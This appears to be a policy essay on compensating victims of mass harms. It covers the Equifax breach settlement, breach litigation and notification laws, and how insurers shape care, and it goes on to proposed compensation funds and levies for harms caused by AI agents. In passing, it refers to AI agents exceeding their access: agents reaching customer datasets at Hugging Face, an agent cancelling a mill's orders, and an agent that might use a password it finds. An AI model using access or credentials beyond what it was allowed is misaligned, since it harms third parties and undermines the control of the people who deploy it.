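Equifax is one of three large American companies that collect records of people's debts and payments and sell them to lenders. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a news site about computer crime, points out that Americans have no legal right to opt out. Many of the people in Equifax's files are therefore more like third parties than customers.

In March 2017 Equifax received a warning about a critical flaw in one of its databases. Its security team ordered staff to fix every vulnerable system within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had, according to the Federal Trade Commission's complaint (FTC, 2019). Hackers got in through the flaw, found administrators' passwords in an unprotected file and collected data for months. They took the names and birth dates of about 147 million people, along with 145.5 million Social Security numbers, which American lenders use to identify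 borrowers.

Equifax announced the breach in September 2017, and more than 300 class actions followed. In July 2019 the company settled with the plaintiffs, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and nearly every state, while denying any wrongdoing. The FTC put the total at between $575 million and $700 million. Governments received $275 million of this.

Equifax's fund for victims started at $380.5 million. The court let the victims' lawyers take $77.5 million of that in fees and up to $3 million in expenses, which left the $300 million that the FTC had announced for consumers. The company promised to add up to $125 million if claims for documented losses used up the fund.

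### How a class settlement works

A class settlement binds people who never took part in the lawsuit, so the court first has to make sure they hear about it. The lawyers in the Equifax case sent several emails to class members, advertised on radio and in newspapers, and opened a call centre. Members had until 19 November 2019 to object, or to leave the class and keep their right to sue, and only 388 objected.

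People who did nothing stayed in the class and, according to Equifax Data Breach Settlement's *Frequently Asked Questions*, gave up every claim against Equifax over the breach, including claims for harm they did not yet know about. This matters because a thief can use a Social Security number ten years after stealing it. The settlement partly offset this by accepting claims for new losses until January 2024 and offering free help with identity theft until January 2029.

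Class members could claim up to $20,000 for documented losses, such as a lawyer's bill for clearing up a fraudulent loan. They could also claim $25 an hour for up to 20 hours spent dealing with the breach. All of them could get four years of free credit monitoring, which warns people when someone applies for credit in their name. Those who already had monitoring could ask for up to $125 in cash instead.

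A judge must find a settlement's terms "fair, reasonable, and adequate" before they bind anyone. The trial judge approved the Equifax settlement in December 2019, but several objectors appealed. The appeal court upheld nearly all of it, reasoning that the victims would have faced serious hurdles at trial and might have won less (Martin, 2021, *In re Equifax Inc. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*). The settlement took effect only in January 2022.

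### What the victims received

The Equifax settlement set aside $31 million for the $125 payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full, or about one victim in 600. News reports had told the public to expect $125, and many people quickly filed claims. Nine days after announcing the settlement, the FTC warned that claimants would get "nowhere near" that sum (Morris, 2019, *Equifax Data Breach Victims Drained Its $31 Million Settlement Fund*). The FTC urged people to take the credit monitoring instead.

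More than 10% of the class, or at least 14.7 million people, eventually made a claim. The appeal court called this response unprecedented and compared it with a claims rate of about 1.7% in another recent breach case.

The first cash payments arrived in December 2022, more than five years after Equifax announced the breach. KrebsOnSecurity estimated that most people got less than $10 and published a letter that had come with a cheque for $6.97. One reader, whose claim for seven and a quarter hours of work was worth $181.25 at $25 an hour, reported receiving $12.77.

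People who could document their losses did far better. The settlement's administrator says it paid tens of thousands of such claims in full, many for more than $100. Money was left over, so the administrator lifted the limits on the other cash payments and sent a second round in late 2024. The settlement bars Equifax from getting any of the remainder back. This rule is valuable because a company that could keep unclaimed money would gain from a confusing claims form.

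Equifax (2024) puts the amount set aside for cash payments at about $70 million. If that covers both rounds, as it appears to, the victims received about 48 cents each on average, and less in total than their lawyers. Much of the rest of the fund paid for credit monitoring and help with identity theft, which are useful to people who become victims of fraud but worth little to those who already have these services.

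The arithmetic of later settlements has been similar. In 2022 T-Mobile agreed to pay $350 million over a breach that affected about 76 million people, and offered claimants without documented losses $25, or $100 if they had lived in California. An equal share for every victim would have been less than $5, even before lawyers' fees, so the offer was affordable only because most people were unlikely to claim. If 1.7% of victims claimed, an equal share would be about $270 each. In 2024 an appeal court rejected the $78.75 million fee for the victims' lawyers as unreasonable.

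### Why the harm is hard to prove

To sue in an American federal court, a person must show a real injury that has happened or is about to happen, and trace it to the defendant. Victims of the Equifax breach argued that the risk of identity theft was an injury. The appeals court agreed, because the hackers had taken Social Security numbers and dozens of plaintiffs said thieves had already used their identities.

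Three weeks later, in a different case, the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone cannot support a claim for damages. Lower courts have since looked for signs that stolen data has been misused. In 2023 the court that had ruled on Equifax let a case over a restaurant company's breach proceed because the stolen data had appeared on the dark web, a part of the internet where criminals trade. This account comes from a case summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had argued against that result.

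Tracing the injury to its source can be even harder. Suppose a woman discovers in 2021 that someone has taken out a loan in her name. The thief needed her Social Security number, which could have come from Equifax, her employer, a hospital or a letter in her rubbish. In a survey cited in a draft of Romanosky and colleagues' study of notification laws, 56% of identity theft victims did not know how the thief had got their information.

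American prosecutors have charged four Chinese military officers with the Equifax hack, and the company says there is still no evidence that anyone has sold or used the data. If that is right, many of the claimants who suffered identity theft were victims of another breach. The settlement avoided this problem by paying for losses "fairly traceable" to the Equifax breach, without requiring the kind of proof needed at trial.

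These difficulties affect which companies get sued. In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti studied more than 230 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and about six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. Companies were also 30% more likely to settle when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss. Companies that offer monitoring may differ in other ways, but the correlation suggests that a company can avoid many lawsuits by offering this fairly cheap service.

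### Do breaches cost companies enough to change their security?

Every American state now requires companies to tell people when their data has leaked. Supporters hoped that these laws would help people protect themselves and embarrass companies into better security. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft reports to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 across states that adopted the laws at different times, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

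*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimated the effect of each provision separately by comparing states that adopted it with a weighted mix of other states with similar earlier trends in identity theft. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. Basic notices to victims and a right for victims to sue each cut reports by 3–5%. Requiring companies to disclose even breaches with a low risk of harm raised reports by about 5%, perhaps because people who receive too many notices stop reading them.

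Neither study shows that companies became more careful, since identity theft can also fall when people who get a notice freeze their credit. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, looked at the breaches themselves and found no fall in their number or size after states passed the laws. But the laws also reveal breaches that companies would once have kept quiet, which could hide a real improvement. Still, Kesari's results also suggest that the laws did little to make companies more careful. The provisions that helped people protect themselves had the largest effects, while those meant to punish companies through their reputations did little or made matters worse.

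Customers do not seem to punish companies much either. In 2014 hackers stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, a chain of hardware stores. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) used one large bank's debit card records for 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. They reasoned that angry customers could easily switch if Lowe's, the main competitor, had a store within three miles. The 188 Home Depot stores with a Lowe's nearby did no worse after the news than the 114 without one.

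Sales varied so much that the study could have missed a fall of 10% or more. Its data on customer visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss of customers that occurred at the same rate in both groups of stores.

Share prices usually fall only briefly after a company discloses a breach. One study that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that they fell by 0.6% on the day of disclosure and soon recovered. Equifax was an exception, as its shares lost about a third of their value, roughly $6 billion, in the week after it announced its breach. Its chief executive left within three weeks of the announcement. The shares had regained most of that loss by the time of the settlement.

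### Are settlements a cheap licence fee?

Critics say that settlements let companies pay a small charge for carelessness and carry on. Equifax's revenue was $1.24 billion in the third quarter of 2022, so even the settlement's $700 million maximum equalled only about seven weeks of revenue.

Unlike a flat levy, a settlement is a cost that a company can avoid entirely by preventing the breach. But the settlement may be far smaller than the harm. Suppose a developer's agents have a 10% chance each year of leaking the personal details of 50 million strangers, who would lose an average of $20 each in fraud and wasted time. The total harm would be $1 billion, but the developer expects to settle for $100 million. Better isolation of the data would cost $20 million a year and halve the risk. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $5 million in expected settlements,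 so the developer would not pay for it.

Defenders of settlements reply that the cash is the least important part. Equifax had to spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years, more than it paid to victims and governments combined. An outside assessor checks the security programme by sampling documents and interviewing staff, and the court can enforce it. The FTC's order also requires the board to certify each year that the company has complied. These terms address the original failure, in which managers gave an order and nobody checked that staff had carried it out.

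The reply is a good one for Equifax, although the company might have spent much of the money anyway. It says it has spent more than $1.5 billion on security and technology since the breach, well over the required minimum. The threat of an order to spend on security deters other companies less than the amount suggests, because they would get better systems for their money. The Equifax order also came two years after the data was stolen.

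Loss of reputation could deter companies if it were large enough. In the example, the developer would need to expect each leak to cost it another $300 million in lost business before isolation was worth the money. The fall in Equifax's shares shows that losses this large can follow an extraordinary breach, but studies of ordinary breaches give little reason to expect them. The critics are therefore mostly right about the cash. The security programmes, which in effect regulate one company at a time, are a better argument for settlements.

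### Which agent harms look like a data breach?

The harm by AI agents that most resembles these data breaches is the exposure of personal data. If the customer datasets that OpenAI's agents accessed at Hugging Face had contained Social Security numbers, the people listed in them would have had the same trouble proving their claims as Equifax's victims.

A class action could also combine many small losses of other kinds, such as lost places in fitness classes, if one fault in one model had caused them all. A court would probably refuse to treat the victims as a class if the agents had gone wrong in different ways.

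Harm caused by an AI agent may be easier to trace than harm from a data breach, because the agent's logs can show, for example, which booking it cancelled and when. But the developer or deployer usually holds the logs, and breach notification laws cover leaked personal data, so nobody would have to tell the person whose booking was cancelled.

The flour mill, by contrast, knows which orders it lost, on what day and for how much. A settlement that divided a fixed sum among everyone harmed by the same model might offer it a few hundred dollars for a $40,000 loss. Unless the mill noticed the emailed notice and opted out in time, it would lose any right it had to sue for the rest.

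## Do firms take more care when a fund or an insurer pays?

Equifax paid for its own settlement. When a fund or an insurer pays instead, the company responsible has less to lose, so in theory it will take less care unless its levy or premium rises with its risk. Researchers have measured this effect among American petrol stations, employers and drivers, and the history of anaesthesia is another case.

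### Leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can rust and leak into drinking water. Since the late 1980s, US federal rules have required tank owners to show that they can pay to clean up a leak and compensate third parties. Most owners do this by buying insurance that covers at least $1 million per leak, or by joining a state fund where one exists.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a fund in 1988 or 1989. Such funds typically charged owners $100 per tank a year and raised the rest from a fuel tax of about a cent a gallon. A station with a rusting 30-year-old tank paid the same fee as one with a new fibreglass tank. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims. From July 1995, Michigan tank owners had to buy private insurance.

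*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to compare a fund with private insurers. The study followed about 236,000 tanks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. The private premiums depended heavily on risk. Zurich, a large insurer, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An earlier leak added 10–20%. Another insurer refused to cover a typical 1975 system that had no protection against rust.

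| State | Who paid for leaks after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurers | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to upgrade or close old tanks. They fell most in Michigan, where the annual drop was larger than in Illinois by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites. Yin and colleagues attribute this difference to the switch. Over eight years, it amounts to about 3,200 avoided leaks, which would have cost $400 million to clean up.

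That calculation assumes that, without the switch, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by the same absolute amount as Illinois's. But Michigan had older tanks and more leaks to begin with, so its rate had further to fall. If it would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

The premiums gave owners a reason to replace old tanks early. A Michigan owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, at an added cost of roughly $2,700 in financing and other expenses. An Illinois owner would have gained nothing from the fund by doing so. Among stations that stayed open throughout, the number of tanks over 20 years old held steady in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from these stations, and the rest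 came from stations that closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the ones it lost had been much more likely to leak.

Michigan's owners may instead have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because inspectors check the ground when an owner removes a tank, and failing to report a suspected leak can bring a fine of $11,000 a day. A harder problem is that only one state switched, so anything else that changed in Michigan around 1995 could have contributed. Yin and colleagues called for other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds.

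The study compares a flat price with a risk-based one, so a fund that charged by the age and type of tank might have done just as well. But public funds seem to find it hard to be strict. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that states did not always use their power to refuse payment to owners who had broken the technical rules. Refusing would have left the leak in the ground. A private insurer could avoid this dilemma by refusing to insure a bad tank before it leaked.

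Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines don't make owners careful when their firms are small and can't afford to pay. Compulsory insurance also makes the regulator's job easier, because checking that a gas station has a policy is quicker than inspecting its tanks.

### Workplace deaths

American employers generally have to carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays an injured worker's medical bills and part of their lost wages regardless of who was at fault. Workers are not third parties, because they have a contract with the employer and can ask for higher pay if the job is dangerous. Rutgers (2008), introducing a review by the economist John Ruser, lists this extra pay as an incentive for safety, alongside insurance premiums and government standards.

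Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on workplace deaths. They estimated that death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. More generous benefits might make workers less careful, but they also raise premiums, which gives employers more reason to prevent accidents. The effect on employers appears to have been stronger.

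The 20% figure involves a good deal of extrapolation, because every state already had workers' compensation in 1982 and the survey therefore included no workers in a state without it. The estimate is based on differences in benefits, and states with generous benefits may have had safer workplaces for other reasons. The estimate also combines the effects of two changes, because workers' compensation makes employers pay for injuries regardless of fault and then insures them against the cost. The lives saved may be due to the liability, and the insurance may simply not have cancelled out its effect.

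Experience rating, in which an employer's premium rises and falls with its own claims, applies mainly to large firms. A firm with 5,000 workers has enough injuries each year for an insurer to judge it individually. An accident-free year at a firm with ten workers is weak evidence that it is safe, so its premium mostly reflects the average for its industry.

*Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* used this difference between small and large firms as a test. When benefits rise, workers have more reason to claim, but a large firm also has more reason to prevent injuries because it will pay for them through its premium. Injury rates should therefore rise less in large firms. The study found this pattern in 25 manufacturing industries.

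However, a firm that pays its own claims also has a reason to dispute them or discourage workers from reporting injuries. Large firms are more likely to have the staff to do this. A firm can hide a back injury much more easily than a death, so Viscusi and Moore's measure is more reliable, even if their estimate is rough.

The same difference would matter among firms that deploy AI agents. A restaurant chain with one AI purchasing agent is like the firm with ten workers, because an insurer could not tell from a year without claims whether the chain had been careful or lucky.

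### Car insurance and road deaths

Twenty-two American states required drivers to have insurance in 1975, and 45 did by 1997. Sixteen states had also adopted no-fault rules by 1975. Under these rules, an injured driver's own insurer pays for the injury, and the driver can usually sue whoever caused the crash only if the injury is serious or costly enough.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared road deaths across US states from 1970 to 1998. They allowed for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as income and unemployment. Because states with no-fault rules also required insurance, they compared these states with others that required insurance but let injured people sue as usual. They estimated that no-fault limits on lawsuits raised road deaths by about 6%.

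Cohen and Dehejia's evidence on compulsory insurance is weaker. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Direct estimates of the laws' effect on deaths were positive or negative depending on the years and enforcement rules they included. They then used the laws to estimate the effect of insuring drivers who bought insurance only because they had to. By this method, each percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers raised deaths by about 2%.

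If that is right, a typical compulsory insurance law should have raised deaths by nearly 5%, an increase large enough that the direct estimates should show it more clearly. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful once driving without insurance was illegal, which would have hidden part of the increase. This is plausible, but they had no direct measure of how carefully those drivers drove.

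Other researchers disagree about whether no-fault rules increase road deaths. Cohen and Dehejia report that an early study by Landes found more deaths under no-fault, and that Zador and Lund found the opposite when they repeated it with more years of data. Two other American studies found no significant effect. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) examined every state from 1982 to 1994 and found higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault, after allowing for the possibility that accident rates influenced which states adopted it. Studies in Quebec, Australia and New Zealand also found increases.

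On balance, the research suggests that deaths increase somewhat, though the size of the increase is uncertain. Even a small increase is surprising, because the risk of dying in a crash should give drivers a stronger reason to take care than any lawsuit. An AI developer's staff face no physical risk when an agent cancels a mill's orders, so removing the threat of lawsuits might reduce a developer's care more than a driver's.

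### How anaesthesia became safer

In the mid-1980s, anaesthetists in Massachusetts paid about five times as much for malpractice insurance as the doctors with the lowest risk. Many of the worst injuries happened because a patient got too little oxygen, for instance when a doctor put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe and didn't notice in time.

In 1985, anaesthetists at Harvard's hospitals began working on new standards, based partly on 13 years of the specialty's losses, according to *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, an article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. The hospitals' insurer, CRICO, belonged to the Harvard medical community and had pushed for lower costs. The American Society of Anesthesiologists soon adopted national standards for monitoring patients.

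The pulse oximeter and the capnograph became central. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures the oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which quickly shows whether the breathing tube is in the right place.

Insurers then rewarded doctors for using them. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes discounts of 15–20% from a Massachusetts insurer in 1987 for anaesthetists who followed the standards and used both devices where appropriate. Insurers in Kansas and Texas offered 25%, and one in Louisiana required the oximeter.

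Early results in Massachusetts showed a sharp fall in claims for injuries from lack of oxygen. The insurer had received six to eight a year, but between January 1988 and February 1990 it received two, compared with the 13 to 17 expected at the old rate. Investigators traced one of the two to faulty equipment. The insurer had received six such claims during the programme's first six months, but none involved a participating anaesthetist.

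The size of the fall is uncertain because accounts of the starting point differ. Pierce's *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (1989) reports 27 serious oxygen-related claims at the same insurer in the 18 months to the end of 1986, more than double Turpin's rate. Pierce, an anaesthetist who led the patient safety foundation, gave much of the credit to the standards and devices, but acknowledged that the causes were "hotly debated" and that better training and better-organised departments might have helped.

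The discounts may not have been essential. Turpin reports that an insurer in Colorado issued safety guidelines without offering a discount or requiring doctors to follow them, and claims against the anaesthetists it insured fell too. Doctors also had professional reasons to change and faced some public pressure. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* mentions a 1982 television documentary whose title included the warning that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage.

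The insurers' records probably mattered more than their discounts. In 1984 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting closed claims (those paid, decided in court or withdrawn) from insurers across the country. Volunteer anaesthetists read each file and recorded what had gone wrong. A single insurer with seven oxygen claims a year would have struggled to find patterns, but by 2001 the project had 5,480 claims of all kinds. Some insurers did similar work themselves. APSF's *Insurer Studies, Cuts Risks* describes one that used closed claims to identify risky habits and design a programme to change them.

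*Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) found that deaths and brain damage fell from 56% of claims for injuries in the 1970s to 32% for those in the 1990s. Breathing problems fell from 36% of claims to 14%, and claims over unnoticed misplaced tubes almost disappeared. These are shares of claims, so they don't show how many patients were harmed or how many operations took place. The files also overrepresent severe injuries, because insurers often don't investigate small claims fully.

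According to *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, a review of randomised trials found that pulse oximeters cut episodes of low blood oxygen by 33–67% but had no significant effect on deaths. Deaths during surgery are so rare that none of the trials was large enough to detect a change in the death rate.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

Legal scholars disagree about how far insurers can make their customers safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that private insurers could often do this better than government. Setting a safety standard takes information, and insurers already collect loss records to set their prices. They also lose money when they misjudge a risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out in a shorter version, published by the Cato Institute, that government regulators are not paid for performance. According to a review in Jotwell,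 a website where law professors recommend each other's work, competition also gives insurers a motive to reduce risk.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, think this hope is misleading. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, for example by making customers pay the first part of each loss. But they think most of these measures only restore some of the care that insurance removes, and that making customers safer than they would be without insurance is much harder.

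Competition may discourage insurers from researching how to prevent accidents with AI agents. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million finding out which tests prevent them. When it offers a discount for those tests, its rivals can copy the discount without paying for the research. Developers can also switch to another insurer and still benefit from safer agents.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing insurance with different alternatives. The tank study compared private insurers with a fund that charged everyone the same, and the insurers did better. Abraham and Schwarcz could accept that result, because it doesn't show that insured stations were more careful than they would have been without insurance. Cohen and Dehejia compared insured drivers with uninsured ones and estimated that insurance made the roads more dangerous.

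Judgment-proof companies, which can't pay for the harm they cause, are better candidates for regulation by insurance. A small petrol station with no cover already takes little care, so even imperfect pressure from an insurer could make it more careful. A large developer that expects to pay for its accidents takes more care, which insurance could reduce. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar point by separating cases in which insurance has a net regulatory effect from those in which it has a net hazard effect. Supporters and critics have now documented examples of both.

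### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and data leaks, including claims by people whose data a company has lost. It may be the closest comparison for AI agents, because both involve software risks that change quickly. In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, concluded that cyber insurers had done little to make their customers improve security.

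Insurers have relied heavily on questionnaires that applicants fill in themselves. Travelers, for example, insured an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. After hackers attacked the manufacturer in 2022, Travelers found that it had used this protection only on its firewall and sued to cancel the policy. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. The questionnaire had not prevented the attack, and the cancellation removed a source of payment for anyone with a claim against the manufacturer.

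Insurers also learn less from each attack than they could. The hacked company's lawyers often run the investigation and limit what investigators write down, because people suing the company might obtain a full report. The insurer may pay the claim without finding out exactly how the hackers got in.

Defenders of insurance reply that cyber insurers lacked good data on losses and practical ways to check their customers' security, and that better-informed insurers could still get firms to take more care. Events around 2020 offer some support. Ransomware attacks, in which hackers lock a company's files and demand payment, became so frequent and costly that many insurers began to insist on simple precautions such as multi-factor authentication and secure backups.

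The reply is a better explanation of the poor record than a reason for optimism. Companies have been able to buy cyber insurance since the late 1990s, but insurers still haven't built a shared record of losses as detailed as the anaesthetists'. Each insurer has a reason to keep its claims data from its rivals. Hackers also change their methods in response to new defences, so old claims become less useful, whereas steel tanks rust in the same way every year.

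### When insurers reduce harm

| | Does the price follow the payer's risk? | Can the insurer see the precautions? | Are losses frequent? | Does anyone pool the claims data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks in Michigan | Yes | Yes, the tank's age and materials | Yes | The state records all reported leaks |
| Workplace injuries | Mainly for large firms | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Car insurance, 1970–1998 | Partly | Hardly at all | Yes | Yes |
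| Anaesthesia | Yes, through discounts | Yes, the monitoring devices | Not for a single insurer | Yes, nationally |
| Cyber insurance | Weakly | Often not | Yes, but the methods change | Very little |

Insurers could see precautions most easily for fuel tanks and anaesthesia, where they could ask for a tank's installation date or require a hospital to own an oximeter. Car insurers had plenty of data and charged more after an accident, but in those years they could not watch how people drove, and safety seems to have got worse. Five cases cannot prove which condition matters most, but these suggest that good data is of limited use if the insurer can't see whether a customer takes care.

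An insurer could check some precautions against harm by AI agents almost as easily as it can check for a double-walled tank. For example, it could leave an old password where a purchasing agent will find it during a test and see whether the agent uses it. If thousands of businesses ran such agents, mistakes like the cancelled flour orders could be frequent enough for the insurer to learn which safeguards work.

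An insurer would learn much more slowly about very large accidents than about leaks. At Michigan's old leak rate, an insurer covering 1,000 stations would have seen about 65 leaks a year. An insurer covering ten developers, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $50 billion accident, would wait an average of five years to see one.

Pooling claims would help only if it were done quickly. Posner reports that anaesthetic injuries took an average of five years to reach the national database. That delay was acceptable because anaesthetists were still using the same basic techniques, but AI developers replace their models within months. A shared record for AI agents would have to collect incidents as they happened, including those that never led to a claim.

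## How would a compensation fund for AI harms work?

Compensation funds for AI harms exist only as proposals so far. A well-known early version appears in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a resolution passed in February 2017. The European Parliament (2017) suggested that producers should have to insure their robots, much as car owners insure their cars, and that a fund should pay for damage no policy covered. Companies might pay into the fund once, when they put a robot on the market, or regularly during the robot's life, and might get limited liability in return. Each robot would have a number in a public register, so anyone dealing with it could look up its fund and the companies behind it.

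The European Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but it had to give reasons if it chose not to (Insurance Journal, 2017). Its 2022 proposals on AI liability did not include such a fund.

### What the proposals would cover

Later proposals address particular gaps in the law. Courts generally hold people liable only for kinds of harm they could have foreseen. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) argues that some machine-learning systems can fail in ways nobody could foresee, which might leave a victim with no claim. It proposes funds similar to the schemes that repay savers when a bank fails. AI companies would have to join a fund for their sector, such as health care, and pay in advance according to their risk. The fund would also accept cases in which a lawsuit was possible but too complicated or expensive.

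Under a European design from 2024, the fund would pay only for death, physical injury and recognised psychological harm. The harm would have to come from a "high-risk" system under the EU's AI Act, a category that includes some medical and hiring software. Victims would not have to prove that the system was defective, which is often the hardest part of a product liability claim. The systems' makers would finance the fund, since the Act already makes them responsible for safety.

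Ha-Chi Tran, a researcher at the London School of Economics, proposes using public money to compensate people harmed in "regulatory sandboxes", programmes in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. Someone harmed in such a test may struggle to prove that the company was careless, because it did what the regulator allowed. Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* compares the rules of five programmes and finds none that clearly make the government share the cost. Utah's rules expressly exempt the state from liability. Tran argues that a government that designs and supervises a test shares responsibility for the results. Tran's *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025) leaves open whether the scheme would replace lawsuits or supplement them.

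Haykel, writing specifically about agents, suggests starting with a pilot in a single field. For example, a fund for financial agents could pay for unauthorised transactions above a set minimum. He warns that if membership were voluntary, the safest developers might opt out to avoid subsidising the rest. Contributions could then become too high to sustain, or victims could receive too little.

| Proposal | Who pays in? | Which harms count? | What must the victim prove? | Can the victim still sue? |
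|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Makers, owners or users of robots | Damage that no insurance covers | Not settled; damage and its cause under strict liability | Yes, but contributors might have limited liability |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | AI companies, according to risk | Harm that is unforeseeable or too hard to litigate | Grounds for an award, but not fault | Only by refusing the fund's award |
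| European design of 2024 | Makers of high-risk systems | Death, physical injury and psychological harm | The injury and its cause, but no defect | Yes for other losses; not settled for injuries |
| Tran | The government | Harm from supervised tests | The harm and its cause, but no fault or defect | Not settled |
| Haykel | AI companies | Categories on a published list | A loss in one of those categories | Possibly, for instance over severe harm |

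The flour mill lost only money, so the 2024 design would pay it nothing. Tran's scheme would not help the mill either, because no regulator was supervising the restaurant chain's agent. That scheme also would not have covered Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own test. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's fund might pay the mill because a lawsuit would cost too much, but the harm was foreseeable, since a developer can easily imagine an agent using a password it finds. Haykel's list is the most promising for the mill because it could include business disruption.

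### What should the levy depend on?

In the earlier example, each of ten developers has agents that cause $10 million of harm a year. One developer adds the $3 million check on passwords, which cuts its own harm to $2 million and the amount the fund must raise to $92 million. All ten have the same revenue, and their agents perform the same number of tasks. In this version, the check uses a second model to review every action, so the careful developer needs 25% more computing power than each of the others.

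| How the fund raises its money | Careful developer's bill | Each careless developer's bill | Change in the careful developer's bill after adding the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on revenue or number of tasks | $9.2 million | $9.2 million | Falls by $0.8 million |
| Levy on computing power | $11.2 million | $9.0 million | Rises by $1.2 million |
| Levy on harm caused | $2 million | $10 million | Falls by $8 million |
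| Levy on revenue, after recourse recovers half of all payments | $5.6 million | $9.6 million | Falls by $4.4 million |
| Developers pay 80% directly, and a revenue levy covers the rest | $3.4 million | $9.8 million | Falls by $6.6 million |
| Levy on harm caused, with the state paying half | $1 million | $5 million | Falls by $4 million |

A levy on revenue is easy to collect because companies already keep accounts, but the amount doesn't depend on safety. A levy on computing power is worse in this example, because checking its agents raises the careful developer's bill. Charging only for computing power used in training, as Trout suggests, would exempt the password check but would still charge developers for training models to behave safely.

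A charge on usage could have the same flaw. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American bill that would tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. If a similar tax financed a victims' fund, it might also apply to the tokens that the second model used to review the first.

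In the table, a levy based on past harm gives developers the right incentive, but it works less well for rare disasters. A developer with a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 billion accident will probably have a clean record until it happens, and a new company has no record. Developers would also have a reason to hide incidents, so the fund would need reports from victims as well.

The fund could base contributions on developers' precautions instead of waiting for harm. *Acting with AI* suggests that insurers could use records of agents' interactions to set premiums, with discounts for systems that have good safeguards. A fund could use the same evidence to reward the developer for the password check as soon as it was installed. At first, though, the fund would have to guess how much each safeguard was worth, because, as Haykel points out, nobody has enough data on agents' failures to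 set contributions accurately. Haykel proposes a federal programme for reporting incidents. A new fund would probably have to start with a fairly crude levy and refine it later, and someone would have to keep pressing for that change once the levy was in place.

### Should the fund pay first or last?

A fund that pays first would compensate the mill at once and then use its right of recourse. A fund of last resort would make the mill seek compensation from the developer, and perhaps the restaurant chain, before applying. The first is clearly better for the mill, but the two can affect developers in much the same way, because the effect depends on how much of a developer's harm somebody eventually traces to it and makes it pay for.

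Erdélyi and Erdélyi note the objection that recourse brings back the slow and costly inquiry into causes that no-fault schemes avoid. But if the fund has already paid the victim, only the fund has to wait for the outcome. The fund would also bring many similar claims, so it could investigate a faulty model once instead of leaving each victim to hire an expert.

Contracts could weaken recourse. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, says in a model state law that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to companies with little ability to test the underlying models. If a contract required the restaurant chain to reimburse the developer for the fund's bill, the developer would again save little by adding the check. A law creating the fund could make such clauses unenforceable when the fault lies in the model.

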